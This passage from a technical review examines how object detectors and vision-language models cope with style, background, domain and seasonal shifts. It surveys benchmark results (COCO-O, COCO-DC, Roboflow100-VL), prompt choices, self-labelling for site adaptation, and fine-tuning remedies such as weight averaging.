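| Sketches | 9.8 | 14.6 | 15.0 | 44.9 |
| COCO-O average | 16.4 | 16.0 | 23.4 | 41.5 |

On COCO-O, OWL-ViT and YOLO-World both lost about 40% of their COCO score, while Grounding DINO lost only 14%. Even with the easier prompts, OWL-ViT did no better on COCO-O than the Faster R-CNN, although its score on ordinary photographs was also lower.

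Strangely, however, Grounding DINO did worst in bad weather, the easiest group for the Faster R-CNN and YOLO-World, and scored 11 points higher on sketches. Crowded scenes don't explain its low score in bad weather, because the weather and cartoon images have similar numbers of objects, yet it scored 14 points higher on cartoons.

Grounding DINO's 14% loss from COCO to COCO-O may also be wrong, because its COCO score of 48.4 comes from the original Grounding DINO paper rather than from Chhipa and colleagues' own tests. They also ran the models on COCO-C, which adds artificial damage to COCO photographs. The mildest change in brightness lowered OWL-ViT's score by 12% and YOLO-World's by 15%. Grounding DINO scored 26.1 on the same images. If it lost a similar share, it would have scored about 30 on the undamaged photographs in this setup. Its COCO-O score would then be more than 10 points higher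 than its COCO score, which would be hard to explain.

*SAM 3* reports scores for several text-prompted models on both tests, which provide a check on these results. The effective robustness figures below come from applying Mao and colleagues' formula to those scores.

| Model | COCO | COCO-O | Effective robustness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Grounding DINO, tiny | 45.7 | 35.3 | +14.7 |
| Grounding DINO, base | 52.5 | 45.5 | +21.9 |
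| LLMDet, large | 55.6 | 49.8 | +24.8 |
| OWLv2 | 38.2 | 42.4 | +25.2 |
| OWLv2, partly fine-tuned on LVIS | 46.1 | 23.9 | +3.2 |
| SAM 3 | 56.4 | 55.7 | +30.3 |

These scores support the claim that Grounding DINO is unusually robust to changes of style, although the tiny version lost 23% rather than 14%. The base version scored 3 points higher on COCO-O than the ordinary DINO detector in Mao and colleagues' tests, despite scoring 6 points lower on COCO. The two models differ in backbone and training data as well as in their use of text, so the prompts may not explain the difference in robustness.

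In the two OWLv2 rows, the version partly fine-tuned on LVIS, which labels COCO's photographs with over 1,000 classes, scored 8 points higher on COCO but, surprisingly, 18 points lower on COCO-O. CLIP similarly lost most of its robustness advantage when researchers trained a classifier on its features using ImageNet. But the two OWLv2 versions did about equally well on a separate test with museum artworks, so style alone may not explain the 18-point drop.

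SAM 3 lost less than 1 point on COCO-O. But on its own benchmark, where the prompts include many phrases for absent objects, it scored lowest on museum artworks out of ten image sources, with 38.1 against an average of 49.6. The phrases differ between sources, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of style, but it suggests that art can still be difficult when the list of possible objects is much longer than COCO's.

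Text prompts don't seem to make a detector robust to changes in style. The EVA and DINOv3 detectors in the earlier table have fixed class lists and did very well on COCO-O, while OWL-ViT and YOLO-World use prompts and did poorly. Fang and colleagues similarly concluded that CLIP's robustness doesn't come from its captions.

### The same objects on new backgrounds

COCO-DC, a benchmark by Malik and colleagues, changes only the background, whereas COCO-O changes the object and its surroundings together. COCO-DC uses 1,127 COCO photographs in which the object stands out clearly from the background. One set of altered backgrounds is adversarial, meaning it was designed to mislead vision models. Others have new colours or textures, or show a different setting generated from an automatically written caption.

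| Background | OWL-ViT | YOLO-World | Grounding DINO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 42.5 | 49.8 | 40.4 |
| Adversarial | 22.8 | 24.6 | 34.7 |
| Based on a caption | 34.2 | 39.5 | 42.6 |
| New colours | 33.4 | 29.3 | 44.4 |
| New textures | 30.6 | 28.4 | 43.9 |

The adversarial backgrounds cut YOLO-World's score by half and OWL-ViT's by nearly as much. Backgrounds at a real site are unlikely to be so misleading, but YOLO-World also lost about 20 points when only the backgrounds' colours or textures changed. Since the objects stayed the same, YOLO-World must depend heavily on their surroundings, or on how natural the whole picture looks.

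Grounding DINO did better on three of the four altered sets than on the originals, while the other models lost between 8 and 21 points on those sets. The new backgrounds may have removed clutter that caused false alarms, but this may not explain the difference by itself, because it should have helped the other models too.

Grounding DINO's low score on the original backgrounds is another reason to doubt its 48.4 on COCO. These photographs are easier than COCO as a whole, and the other two models scored 10 and 16 points higher on them, but Grounding DINO scored 8 points below its published COCO figure. If it also gained 10 to 16 points, its COCO score in this setup would have been between 24 and 30, close to the estimate from the brightness test. Something in the setup may have lowered its scores on ordinary photographs, so its apparent robustness to new backgrounds needs an independent test.

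### Whether cartoons and tattoos can stand in for a new site

COCO-O keeps the classes fixed and changes the images, as a test of a new scene should, but most of the changes are unlike those at a real site. A hard-hat detector in a supermarket must handle a high camera, small and partly hidden heads, and perhaps a blurred picture. Mao and colleagues chose not to create separate groups for small objects, occlusion, lighting or image quality because earlier researchers had already studied them. These problems appear in COCO-O only incidentally, such as when snow covers a bicycle. Weather is the only group whose conditions an outdoor security camera would routinely record.

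COCO-O is also a poor test of false alarms in an empty aisle or tunnel, because the researchers found every image by searching for the objects in it.

Sketches and tattoos test whether a detector can recognize an object by its shape when colour and texture are missing. This could matter for infrared cameras, which also lose colour at night. It's less relevant when the new camera shows the same objects from above.

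Testing on COCO-C is more like switching to a worse camera, and the models rank differently on it. Averaged over its 15 types of image damage, YOLO-World's score fell from 26.7 at the mildest level to 6.3 at the most severe. OWL-ViT's fell from 20.3 to 8.1, and Grounding DINO's from 22.5 to 14.1. YOLO-World had beaten OWL-ViT by 7 points on COCO-O, but it scored lower than OWL-ViT at the most severe level of damage. YOLO-World scored 0.6 on images with the strongest pixelation, which resemble those from a very low-resolution camera.

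GLIP's results also suggest that robustness to new styles does not reliably predict robustness to new locations. Its effective robustness was almost 25 points on COCO-O but far lower in the satellite tests, where fine-tuning on images from another region may have removed some of its advantage.

SAM 3's score drops most sharply on aerial images. *Promptable Concept Segmentation from Above* (2026) reports that, without further training, SAM 3 scores 11.7 on DIOR, an aerial dataset with 20 classes, compared with 55.7 on COCO-O. The datasets differ in classes as well as viewpoint, so the drop doesn't measure the effect of viewpoint alone. But SAM 3's lead over OWLv2 also shrank. On COCO-O, it was 32 points ahead of the version partly fine-tuned on LVIS, while on DIOR it was only 2.3 points ahead of a similar version.

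## Zero-shot detection on one hundred specialised datasets

COCO-O changed the style of its pictures but kept COCO's 80 everyday classes. Many people need a detector for something less common, such as mites on honeybees or faults on a circuit board. A text-prompted detector could save them from labelling images if it recognized the object from its name alone. Testing this requires new kinds of objects, whereas most of the earlier experiments changed only the setting.

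*Roboflow100-VL* (Robicheaux, Popov and colleagues, 2025) assembles 100 datasets for this purpose. Together they have 564 classes, 164,149 images and about 1.36 million labelled boxes. The images include X-rays, circuit boards, wheat fields, invoices, wildfire smoke and volleyball matches.

### Datasets that names alone can't solve

The datasets come from Roboflow Universe, a website where anyone can upload labelled images. It holds more than 500,000 public datasets, so the researchers sorted the detection datasets by number of user stars. They then removed by hand those with common classes, watermarks or only one main object per picture.

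Robicheaux and colleagues also looked for names that are hard to interpret without context. "Button" can mean part of a shirt or part of an electronic device. Other datasets use medical acronyms such as "DIP" and "MCP", which refer to finger joints, or require the detector to tell a volleyball "block" from a "set". Thirty hired annotators then corrected the boxes, although Robicheaux and colleagues say that labels in fields such as medicine are still hard to verify.

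The researchers wanted a benchmark that nobody could solve from the class names alone, so the low zero-shot scores are partly a result of how they selected the datasets. The scores are therefore weak evidence of how well the same models would find cars or people at a new site. A few datasets do show familiar things in unusual images, such as cows from the air, but there is no matching set of ordinary cow pictures, so we can't tell how much the viewpoint matters.

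Four of the seven authors work at Roboflow, which sells tools for labelling images and training detectors, and the other three are at Carnegie Mellon University. A finding that detectors need training on the user's own images suits Roboflow's business, but the datasets are public, so other researchers can repeat the tests.

### Scores from the class names alone

Robicheaux and colleagues tested four text-prompted detectors and two general multimodal models, Gemini and Qwen. A general multimodal model takes in text and images and outputs text, so it gives a box's coordinates as text. The scores use COCO's main metric, out of 100.

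| Model | Type | All 100 datasets | Medical datasets |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Grounding DINO | text-prompted detector | 15.7 | 2.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | general multimodal model | 13.3 | 3.5 |
| MQ-GLIP | text-prompted detector | 12.0 | 1.4 |
| OWLv2 | text-prompted detector | 10.1 | 0.8 |
| Detic | text-prompted detector | 9.5 | 0.8 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 72B | general multimodal model | 5.4 | 1.6 |

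Grounding DINO did best overall, but its score was below the 49.2 it had reached on ODinW-13 (Object Detection in the Wild), an earlier collection of 13 datasets. Both collections draw on Roboflow Universe, so the source of the images is unlikely to explain the difference. The choice of classes is a more likely reason. Gemini's position in the ranking is uncertain because another table in the paper gives its score as 5.6.

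Four of the six models scored below 2 on the medical datasets. The next table shows that detectors can learn from these images. It compares YOLOv8 nano, a very small detector trained on all the labels, with Grounding DINO before and after training on ten labelled objects per class.

| Subject | Classes | Grounding DINO, names only | Grounding DINO, ten objects per class | YOLOv8 nano, all labels |
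| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Aerial | 29 | 21.8 | 31.8 | 50.4 |
| Documents | 88 | 7.9 | 29.6 | 56.4 |
| Plants and animals | 70 | 28.2 | 40.8 | 53.9 |
| Industrial | 122 | 10.3 | 37.5 | 64.3 |
| Medical | 77 | 2.1 | 17.9 | 50.0 |
| Sports | 36 | 13.0 | 33.1 | 49.2 |
| Other | 142 | 18.1 | 32.6 | 54.6 |
| All | 564 | 15.7 | 33.3 | 55.4 |

The industrial datasets were among the hardest for Grounding DINO without training on them, but the easiest for YOLOv8 nano. One plausible reason is that a fixed camera over a conveyor belt takes very similar pictures. That makes the task easy to learn from examples, but it doesn't help a model that hasn't learned what a named machine part looks like.

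Robicheaux and colleagues compared two detectors to separate the effect of bad class names from that of difficult images. Both had trained on ten objects per class and had similar overall scores, but Detic compares image features with the class names, while YOLOv8 never uses the names. On the medical datasets, YOLOv8 medium scored 15.9 and Detic 8.5, which the researchers attribute to ambiguous names. On plants and animals, where the names are clearer, Detic scored 28.4 and YOLOv8 medium 24.0. The two models also differ in design and pretraining, so the names may not explain the whole difference.

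### What ten labelled objects add

Training on just ten objects per class, compared with an average of about 2,400 boxes per class in the full collection, more than doubled Grounding DINO's score, from 15.7 to 33.3. The three sizes of YOLOv8 reached only 20.1 to 21.1 with the same training images.

In the small training sets, each image is guaranteed to have complete labels for only one class. Ordinary training can therefore treat unlabelled objects of other classes as background, as happened with the missing "person" boxes in the helmet data. Robicheaux and colleagues also trained YOLOv8 with a method that counts an object as background only if its class is fully labelled in that image. This raised the scores by 1.5 to 2.7 points, but the best YOLOv8 was still 10 points behind Grounding DINO.

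Broad pretraining therefore helps a great deal when labels are scarce, but a user who can label more images may not need it. With 10% of the training images, YOLOv8 nano scored 39.3, higher than Grounding DINO's score with ten objects per class.

The researchers also ran a competition on 20 of the datasets, again with ten labelled objects per class. Grounding DINO was the best baseline, scoring 33.3, and ten of the 25 teams beat it. The winning team, BEATON, scored 50.1. The team had trained its unpublished detector on five million web images and then on a million examples generated with Qwen. It also tuned its text prompts and used the detector's own predictions to fill in missing labels.

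The second-placed team came within half a point of BEATON using Grounding DINO itself. It varied the training images much more than the baseline had and trained 50 times on each dataset, whereas the baseline used the same short training schedule for every dataset. The team then had Qwen correct some of the class names. Few people setting up a single camera will want to train a model 50 times, but much of the 17-point gain didn't require a new detector.

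A difference of 2 or 3 points on one dataset may also be due to chance. Robicheaux and colleagues trained a small YOLOv8 ten times with different random seeds. The standard deviation of its score was typically 2.7 points on a single dataset, but only 0.2 points for the average over all 100 datasets.

### Fully trained detectors and RF-DETR

Small detectors come much closer to Grounding DINO when all the training labels are available. In *RF-DETR*, Robinson, Robicheaux and colleagues (2025) compared their new detector with several others on the 100 datasets and measured how long each takes to process an image on the same graphics processor.

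| Detector, trained on all the labels | mAP | Milliseconds per image |
| --- | --- | --- |
| YOLOv8 nano | 55.0 | 2.6 |
| YOLOv8 medium | 56.5 | 5.4 |
| RF-DETR nano | 57.8 | 2.5 |
| D-FINE nano | 58.2 | 2.0 |
| Grounding DINO tiny | 62.3 | 310 |
| RF-DETR 2XL | 63.3 | 15.6 |

Grounding DINO tiny beat YOLOv8 nano by about 7 points but took more than 100 times as long per image. At these speeds, one processor could handle about three images a second with Grounding DINO and nearly 400 with YOLOv8 nano. Part of the speed difference comes from software, because Grounding DINO could not run in the optimized format used for the other models.

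RF-DETR has a fixed class list, but its backbone is the broadly pretrained DINOv2. At every training step, Robinson and colleagues randomly vary the image resolution, the number of layers and other settings, so one training run produces thousands of usable versions of the detector. The user picks one fast enough for their hardware. On COCO, switching to the DINOv2 backbone added 2 points. RF-DETR can thus benefit from broad pretraining without text prompts, though the researchers did not repeat the backbone comparison on the 100 datasets.

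RF-DETR 2XL finished 1 point ahead of Grounding DINO tiny and ran about 20 times as fast. The comparison left out larger versions of Grounding DINO. All five of RF-DETR's authors had also worked on the benchmark, so an independent comparison would be useful, although their table does show D-FINE nano beating their own RF-DETR nano by 0.4 points.

The reported gap is much wider for small objects, on which YOLOv8 nano scored 4.8 and Grounding DINO tiny scored 39.2. This could matter for a camera on a high ceiling, but YOLOv8 nano's small-object score is doubtful because its overall score of 55.0 is higher than its scores for small, medium and large objects. The researchers may have averaged the size scores differently for the YOLO models.

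Better COCO scores did not reliably predict better results on the specialised datasets. YOLOv8 medium scored 13 points higher than YOLOv8 nano on COCO, but less than 2 points higher on the specialised datasets. The scoring software can make a bigger difference than that, since YOLOv8 medium scored 2.7 points higher with Ultralytics' own program than with the standard COCO program.

The trained detectors' test images come from the same 100 collections as their training images, so their scores don't show how well the detectors work in new settings.

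### Which names go into the prompt

A text-prompted model's score also depends on which class names the tester gives it. For each test image, the tester can name only the classes that appear in it, or every class in the dataset. On ODinW-13, this choice changed the scores of two general models by 8 and 12 points:

| Model | Only the classes present | Every class |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 43.1 | 30.9 |
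| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 41.9 | 33.7 |

Qwen's developers had published the higher figure for their model. Robicheaux and colleagues argue that the prompt should include every class, because researchers normally test detectors that way. Whether it does changes which of the two models scores higher.

To illustrate the effect, suppose a test has ten photographs. Two show one hard hat each, and three others each show a shopper in a yellow cap. The model finds both hard hats, with scores of 0.80 and 0.60. If asked to look for hard hats in the other pictures, it also mistakes the three caps for hard hats, with scores of 0.90, 0.70 and 0.65.

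| Names in the prompt | Photographs searched for hard hats | Correct boxes | False alarms | AP for "hard hat" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Only the classes present | 2 | 2 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Every class | 10 | 2 | 3 | 0.45 |

Both rows test the same model, but in the first, the tester has already told it which photographs contain a hard hat, so it only has to locate the hat. That is a reasonable test for someone who points at a picture and asks where the red cup is, but a poor one for a security camera, because the operator doesn't know in advance what will appear. Chhipa and colleagues' COCO-O scores have the same weakness.

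A detector that searches every frame for hard hats in a shop that has none is in the second situation all day, and every box it reports is a false alarm. Under the first method, a tester would never have it search for hard hats there.

Even the stricter method can't fully measure a detector's performance in such a shop. If a test set contains no hard hats, recall is zero divided by zero, so AP for that class is undefined. The operator would need to count false alarms directly, for example per thousand frames, since even a low rate matters when real hard hats are so rare.

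### SAM 3's separate judgement of presence

SAM 3, which did well on COCO-O, has a component meant for this problem. Its "presence head" separates recognizing a concept from locating it (*SAM 3*). According to *CoCo-SAM3* (2026), the model outputs a map of where the named object might be and one score for whether the object is in the image.

The rules of probability show why this could help. For a particular box,

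$$P(\text{box shows a hat}) = P(\text{hat in image}) \times P(\text{box shows a hat} \mid \text{hat in image})$$

Suppose a yellow cap resembles a hard hat, and the second factor is 0.70. If the first factor, the estimated probability that the image contains any hard hat, is 0.05, the cap scores 0.035, far below a threshold of 0.5. But if a contractor wearing a real hard hat walks into view, the first factor might rise to 0.95. The cap would then score 0.67, and the model would report it as a second hard hat.

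Scoring presence from the whole image could also create a new shortcut. If few training images show hard hats among supermarket shelves, the model might give the contractor's helmet a low presence score and miss it. Checking for this would require shop footage with and without real helmets.

SAM 3's presence score did not give it an advantage on specialised objects. In *DetPO*, Gare, Peri and colleagues (2026) tested SAM 3 on the 20 competition datasets. Given only class names, it scored 16.3 and Grounding DINO scored 16.8, whereas on COCO-O SAM 3 had been 10 points ahead of the base version of Grounding DINO. A presence score is useful only if the model can match the name to the object. A model that can't recognise an "MCP" joint may give a low presence score to an X-ray that contains one.

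### General multimodal models in 2026

Gare and colleagues, also at Carnegie Mellon and Roboflow, tested newer general models on the same 20 datasets in March 2026. Gemini 3 Pro scored 21.9 from class names alone, compared with 15.5 for Gemini 2.5 Pro in the 2025 paper. It outscored every specialised text-prompted detector in the comparison. Newer versions may do better, but a literature search found no later scores for general models.

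| Model | All 20 datasets | Plants and animals | Sports | Medical |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SAM 3, names only | 16.3 | 17.1 | 14.2 | 2.0 |
| Grounding DINO, names only | 16.8 | 33.7 | 5.1 | 0.4 |
| LLMDet, names only | 17.2 | 33.6 | 6.7 | 0.7 |
| Gemini 3 Pro, with instructions and example images | 23.8 | 31.3 | 26.9 | 2.6 |
| Gemini 3 Pro, with DetPO | 26.3 | 35.4 | 28.2 | 3.9 |
| Grounding DINO, trained on ten objects per class | 33.4 | 45.7 | 26.3 | 23.3 |

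Written instructions and example images together raised Gemini 3 Pro's score by about 2 points. Earlier models often couldn't make use of them. In the 2025 tests on all 100 datasets, replacing bare class names with detailed instructions cut Gemini 2.5 Pro's score from 13.3 to 6.1. GPT-4o had drafted those instructions and people had corrected them, but instructions written entirely by people worked no better on the 20-dataset subset.

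DetPO, a method by Gare and colleagues, improves the prompt. It has the model look for objects in a few labelled images, then shows it the worst mistakes it made. The model broadens its description of a class after missing an object and narrows it after a false alarm. In a volleyball example, it dropped "black jersey" after missing a player in another colour and added "actively jumping" after a false alarm. The result is ordinary text, so the method works even with models that users can't retrain.

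General models are also at a disadvantage in these tests because they don't normally give each box a confidence score. Robicheaux and colleagues gave every such box a score of 1.0, which lowers the models' AP because AP depends on ranking boxes by score. When they used a separate image-and-text model to score the boxes, Gemini 2.5 Pro's AP on the 20 datasets rose from 5.7 to 8.3, and Qwen2.5-VL's rose from 7.4 to 9.7.

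Some of the low scores come from how people use these models. Qwen3-VL, for example, labelled nearly all juvenile wild boars and piglets as adults. Gare and colleagues improved its prompt with DetPO, then asked it whether each box contained the named class and used the probability of "yes" as the box's score. With these changes, it correctly identified 63% of the juveniles and 79% of the piglets. Over all 20 datasets, the two steps together raised Qwen3-VL's score from 11.9 to 21.6.

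Better descriptions did not help on the medical datasets, where Qwen3-VL stayed below 1. Gare and colleagues suspect that the model had learned too little about this kind of image for them to be useful. Grounding DINO improved from 0.4 to 23.3 on these datasets after training on ten objects per class, so labelled examples can help where the prompts did not.

Gare and colleagues expect the next generation of general models to overtake detectors trained in this way. The improvement from Gemini 2.5 to Gemini 3 makes that plausible, but the trained Grounding DINO was still 7 points ahead, and the 2025 competition winner had scored 50.1. Future results on these datasets may also be harder to interpret, because the images are public and Gare and colleagues warn that images sent to a company's model could be used in later training.

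### Defects on a real production line

Text prompts are attractive for factory inspection because a manufacturer with many products would otherwise need labelled defects for each one. In 2025, researchers tested several recent foundation models on their own industrial images and on public inspection datasets. The models did well on the public images, but all failed on the industrial ones.

The public images may have been in the models' pretraining data, or their defects may have been easier to see. The word "defect" could also be part of the problem, because it doesn't specify which standard applies. A scratch that makes a camera lens unusable may be acceptable on a bracket.

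Qwen3-VL made similar errors on fishplates, the metal bars that join two lengths of rail. It labelled 98% of the sound ones as defective. After Gare and colleagues improved the prompt and rescored the boxes, it still recognized at most 12% of the sound fishplates. An inspector using it would have to recheck nearly every sound part. A manufacturer considering such a model should therefore include plenty of sound parts from its own line in the test.

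## Adapting a detector to one site, and what happens when that site changes

A security camera may stay on one wall for years while its surroundings change with the seasons. The Roboflow100-VL results don't show how well a trained detector works after such changes. Justad (2026), in *Self-Supervised Fixed-Scene Adaptation for Object-Detection in Real-Time Surveillance*, adapted detectors to single cameras, then tested the detectors adapted to one summer scene on a winter version of that scene. The study is a master's thesis from Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden, with advisers from the camera maker Axis Communications.

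### Detectors that label their own training images

Justad's thesis compares how well detectors find people and vehicles in Scenes100, a collection of videos from 100 fixed cameras in 16 countries. It tests two sizes of YOLO11 and two sizes of RF-DETR, the detector built on the broadly pretrained DINOv2. All four had already been trained on COCO.

Labelling thousands of frames by hand for every camera would be too expensive, so Justad took 9,000 unlabelled frames from each one, covering roughly half an hour, and had software label them in four ways:

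1. The detector labelled the frames itself, and Justad kept every box with a confidence of at least 0.5.
2. The detector labelled the frames itself with two aids. It searched overlapping windows of each frame as well as the whole frame, so that small objects kept more of their pixels. A tracking program then followed each object forwards and backwards through the video, and accepted boxes with a confidence as low as 0.01 if they fitted the object's path.
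3. Two larger detectors labelled the frames together, and a more powerful tracker filled the gaps.
4. SAM 3 labelled the frames from the prompts "person", "car", "truck" and "bus".

Each detector then trained on its labels for two passes through the frames. Justad froze the backbone and trained everything after it. The table gives the average score over all 100 cameras, measured on hand-labelled frames. The score is COCO's main metric, out of 100, with people and vehicles weighted by how many of each a scene contains.

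| Detector | Before adaptation | Own boxes | Own boxes, with windows and tracking | Two larger detectors | SAM 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RF-DETR medium | 45.4 | 44.0 | 47.8 | 45.4 | 47.6 |
| RF-DETR nano | 41.1 | 37.2 | 43.7 | 44.5 | 46.6 |
| YOLO11 large | 42.3 | 30.6 | 44.4 | 41.5 | 47.2 |
| YOLO11 nano | 24.1 | 16.6 | 29.8 | 34.5 | 37.5 |

All four detectors got worse when trained on the boxes they had predicted with high confidence. The average recall of YOLO11 large fell from 49% to 32%. Training treated everyone the detector had missed as background, as happened with the unlabelled people in the helmet data.

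The extra windows and tracking supplied enough of the missing boxes to turn this loss into a gain for every detector. For example, a detector may give a person a score of 0.8 in one frame and 0.2 in the next as they walk behind a lamp post, and the tracker can connect the two boxes.

SAM 3's labels helped the small detectors most, partly because a small detector has more to learn from a much larger model. With these labels, RF-DETR nano scored higher than the unadapted RF-DETR medium. YOLO11 nano nearly tripled its score on small objects, from 4.3 to 12.1, but overall it still scored below the unadapted YOLO11 large. However, the labels lowered RF-DETR medium's score on large objects from 66.5 to 61.9.

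### The same camera in winter

For the seasonal test, Justad used Google's image generator Nano Banana Pro to turn one camera's summer test frames into snowy ones. The detectors had trained only on summer frames from that camera. The table shows the results after ordinary fine-tuning on SAM 3's labels, with the change from the unadapted detector in brackets.

| Detector | Summer, unadapted | Summer, adapted | Winter, unadapted | Winter, adapted |
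| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RF-DETR medium | 50.6 | 53.7 (+6%) | 66.0 | 67.3 (+2%) |
| RF-DETR nano | 45.0 | 52.9 (+17%) | 57.5 | 65.6 (+14%) |
| YOLO11 large | 52.7 | 59.1 (+12%) | 67.6 | 66.9 (−1%) |
| YOLO11 nano | 29.9 | 41.0 (+37%) | 45.3 | 46.4 (+2%) |

Across all labelling and training methods, Justad adapted 32 detectors to this scene, and 23 of them beat their unadapted versions in summer. In winter, all 23 had a smaller percentage lead over those versions, and 14 had no lead left. Six of the nine that kept a lead were versions of RF-DETR nano.

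The percentages make the loss look larger than it was for some detectors, because the unadapted scores were higher in winter. RF-DETR nano gained about 8 points from adaptation in both seasons, but YOLO11 nano's gain shrank from 11 points to 1.

Justad also tried to use the fixed background, averaging many frames without their moving objects to get a picture of the empty scene. The detector then received each new frame along with the result of subtracting that picture from it. With SAM 3's labels, this raised RF-DETR medium's summer gain from 6% to 13%, but in winter the detector scored 1% below its unadapted version. Justad suggests that the detector had overfitted to the background, much as the wildlife classifiers may have learned to rely on a familiar stream bed.

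The evidence for a seasonal loss is still thin because it comes from one scene, with one training run per detector. The image generator also removed some people when it changed the weather. The summer frames contained 485 labelled people and the winter ones 344, so Justad had to correct some labels by hand. If the missing people were mostly small or half hidden, their absence would help explain why even the unadapted detectors scored higher in winter. Real winter footage would also have shorter days and perhaps snow on the lens.

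Justad's labelling methods build on peer-reviewed work. RoyChowdhury and colleagues used tracking to add boxes that a detector had missed in unlabelled video. Zhang and Hoai, who created Scenes100, combined two detectors with tracking and information about the background. According to Justad, both methods improved accuracy without human labels from the new scene. A literature search found no peer-reviewed test of how detectors adapted in this way perform after the season changes.

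The hard-hat project that used 300 site images is also student work, done as an internship project at EPFL, a Swiss technical university (Gasmi, 2025, *AI-driven Hazard Detection for Workplace Safety in Construction Industry*). Gasmi's summary gives no before-and-after scores for the fine-tuning and reports no test after a site had changed, so it supports only the first half of Justad's result, that adaptation helps at the site itself.

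### How fine-tuning can undo robustness

Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, explain with a very simple network how training on one kind of image can make a model worse on another. The network computes a feature from its input, and its last layer multiplies that feature by a number v:

$$f(x) = v\,(b_1 x_1 + b_2 x_2)$$

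Suppose x₁ measures a cue that appears at a site in summer, and x₂ measures one that appears only in winter. The correct output is 2(x₁ + x₂). Pretraining has set b₁ and b₂ to 1 because both cues matter equally, but the last layer is new and v starts at 0. In every summer training image, x₁ is 1 and x₂ is 0.

| What the training changes | v | b₁ | b₂ | Output for the summer cue | Output for the winter cue |
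| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Last layer only | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Everything at once | 1.25 | 1.60 | 1 | 2 | 1.25 |

If only the last layer can change, v rises to 2 and the network is right in both seasons. If everything can change, v and b₁ rise together until their product is 2. But b₂ stays at 1 because x₂ is zero in every training image, so changing b₂ would not reduce the error. The network is therefore right on summer images, but its winter output is too low. The values in the table assume very small training steps.

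Kumar and colleagues' remedy is to train the last layer first and then the whole network. In this example, v reaches 2 in the first stage, which leaves no error for the second stage to correct. In a real network, the second stage still changes the features, but less than ordinary fine-tuning does. On one set of animal photographs, the change was about 20 times smaller.

The researchers tested the remedy on image classifiers, starting from CLIP and other pretrained models. The table shows average accuracy over six tests whose images resemble the training images and ten whose images differ from them.

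| Training method | Images like the training ones | Shifted images |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Everything at once | 85.1% | 59.3% |
| Last layer only | 82.9% | 66.2% |
| Last layer first, then everything | 85.7% | 68.9% |

In the test closest to a change of place, the models were trained to classify satellite images of North America and then tested on images of Africa and Europe. Accuracy on the new continents was 32.0% when all layers were trained at once and 36.8% when the last layer was trained first.

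Stopping training earlier did not solve the problem. Even when Kumar and colleagues used the shifted test images to choose the best stopping point, ordinary fine-tuning reached only 61.3%, below the 67.1% from training the last layer alone.

Ordinary fine-tuning did better than training only the last layer in two cases, when the shifted images closely resembled the training images, as in ImageNetV2, and when the pretrained features were poor. Someone with a weak pretrained model may therefore gain little from preserving its features.

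These results may not carry over directly to detectors. *Mind the Backbone* (2023) reports that the benefit of training a detector's later layers first, and then the whole detector, depended on the detector's design. Discouraging large changes to the backbone's weights helped across a wider range of designs.

Justad froze the backbones, so training could not damage them in this way, but the detectors still lost much of their advantage in winter. One possible reason is that Justad gave each detector a new head for its two classes and trained it together with the neck, the pretrained layers between the backbone and the head. This resembles training all the layers at once, so the neck's features may have shifted towards summer images. Training the head alone first would test this explanation.

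### Averaging the old and new weights

Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2021), in *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models*, propose a remedy that an operator can apply after fine-tuning. They average each weight in the fine-tuned model with the same weight in the pretrained one:

$$\theta = (1-a)\,\theta_{\text{pretrained}} + a\,\theta_{\text{fine-tuned}}$$

If a weight was 0.20 before fine-tuning and 0.60 afterwards, a = 0.5 gives a weight of 0.40. This produces a single network of the same size, so processing an image takes no longer.

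The benefit is easiest to see when fine-tuning has changed only the last layer, because averaging the weights is then the same as averaging the two models' scores. Suppose the pretrained model scores a snow-covered car 3.0 for "car" and 1.0 for "background", while the fine-tuned model wrongly scores it 0.5 and 1.5. The averages are 1.75 and 1.25, so the combined model correctly answers "car". On a summer picture, the fine-tuned model may be more confident and outweigh a mistake by the pretrained model. Wortsman and colleagues found that the pretrained model was usually more confident on shifted images, and the fine-tuned model on images like its training data.

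That simple guarantee doesn't hold when fine-tuning has changed every layer. Averaging two networks trained separately from random starting points usually produces a network that does no better than guessing. Averaging the fine-tuned and pretrained models probably works because the fine-tuned model started from the pretrained one and stayed close enough to it.

Wortsman and colleagues tested the method with a large CLIP model on ImageNet and five of its shifted variants:

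| Model | ImageNet | Average of the shifted tests |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CLIP, zero-shot | 76.6% | 73.4% |
| CLIP, fine-tuned on ImageNet | 86.2% | 68.6% |
| Average of the two, a = 0.5 | 86.8% | 76.9% |

The averaged model beat both originals on both measures. A test at the site isn't enough to choose a fine-tuned model. In another of their experiments, two training runs with different learning rates scored within 0.3 points of each other on ImageNet but differed by as much as 8 points on shifted images.

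Averaging depends on the pretrained model already being reasonably good at the task. On the wildlife images of iWildCam, where zero-shot CLIP does badly, Wortsman and colleagues still measured a gain of 6.2 points at new cameras, but *Robust and Efficient Finetuning of Vision Foundation Models via Implicit Ensembling* (2025) reports no benefit. Averaging also adds less to newer fine-tuning methods. In *Difference Vector Equalization for Robust Fine-tuning of Vision-Language Models* (2025), a method called DiVE scored 63.2% on shifted images without averaging and 63.5% with it.

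Researchers have since applied weight averaging to detectors. *Scaling Open-Vocabulary Object Detection* (2023), which introduced OWLv2, reports that fine-tuning improves the detector on the target dataset but weakens it elsewhere. Averaging the original and fine-tuned weights, with 40% weight on the fine-tuned ones, eased this trade-off. *WiSE-OD* (2025) fine-tuned COCO detectors on infrared images and averaged their weights with the originals, which consistently made the detectors more robust to shifted and damaged images.

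An operator can average only the layers that both models have. Justad's new two-class heads have no counterpart in the COCO detectors, so using weight averaging there would require keeping COCO's original classes or averaging only the neck.

### Using a foundation model to label site images

SAM 3 improved all four of Justad's detectors without human labels. It is too large to run on most cameras, but it only has to run once, on a server, and the small detector then works without it.

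Gasmi used Grounding DINO to draw boxes from text prompts and SAM (an earlier model in the same family as SAM 3) to outline the objects, and people corrected selected images. This produced 4,147 labelled images of protective equipment. A large YOLOv8 detector trained on them reached an mAP of 84.3% at an IoU of 0.5.

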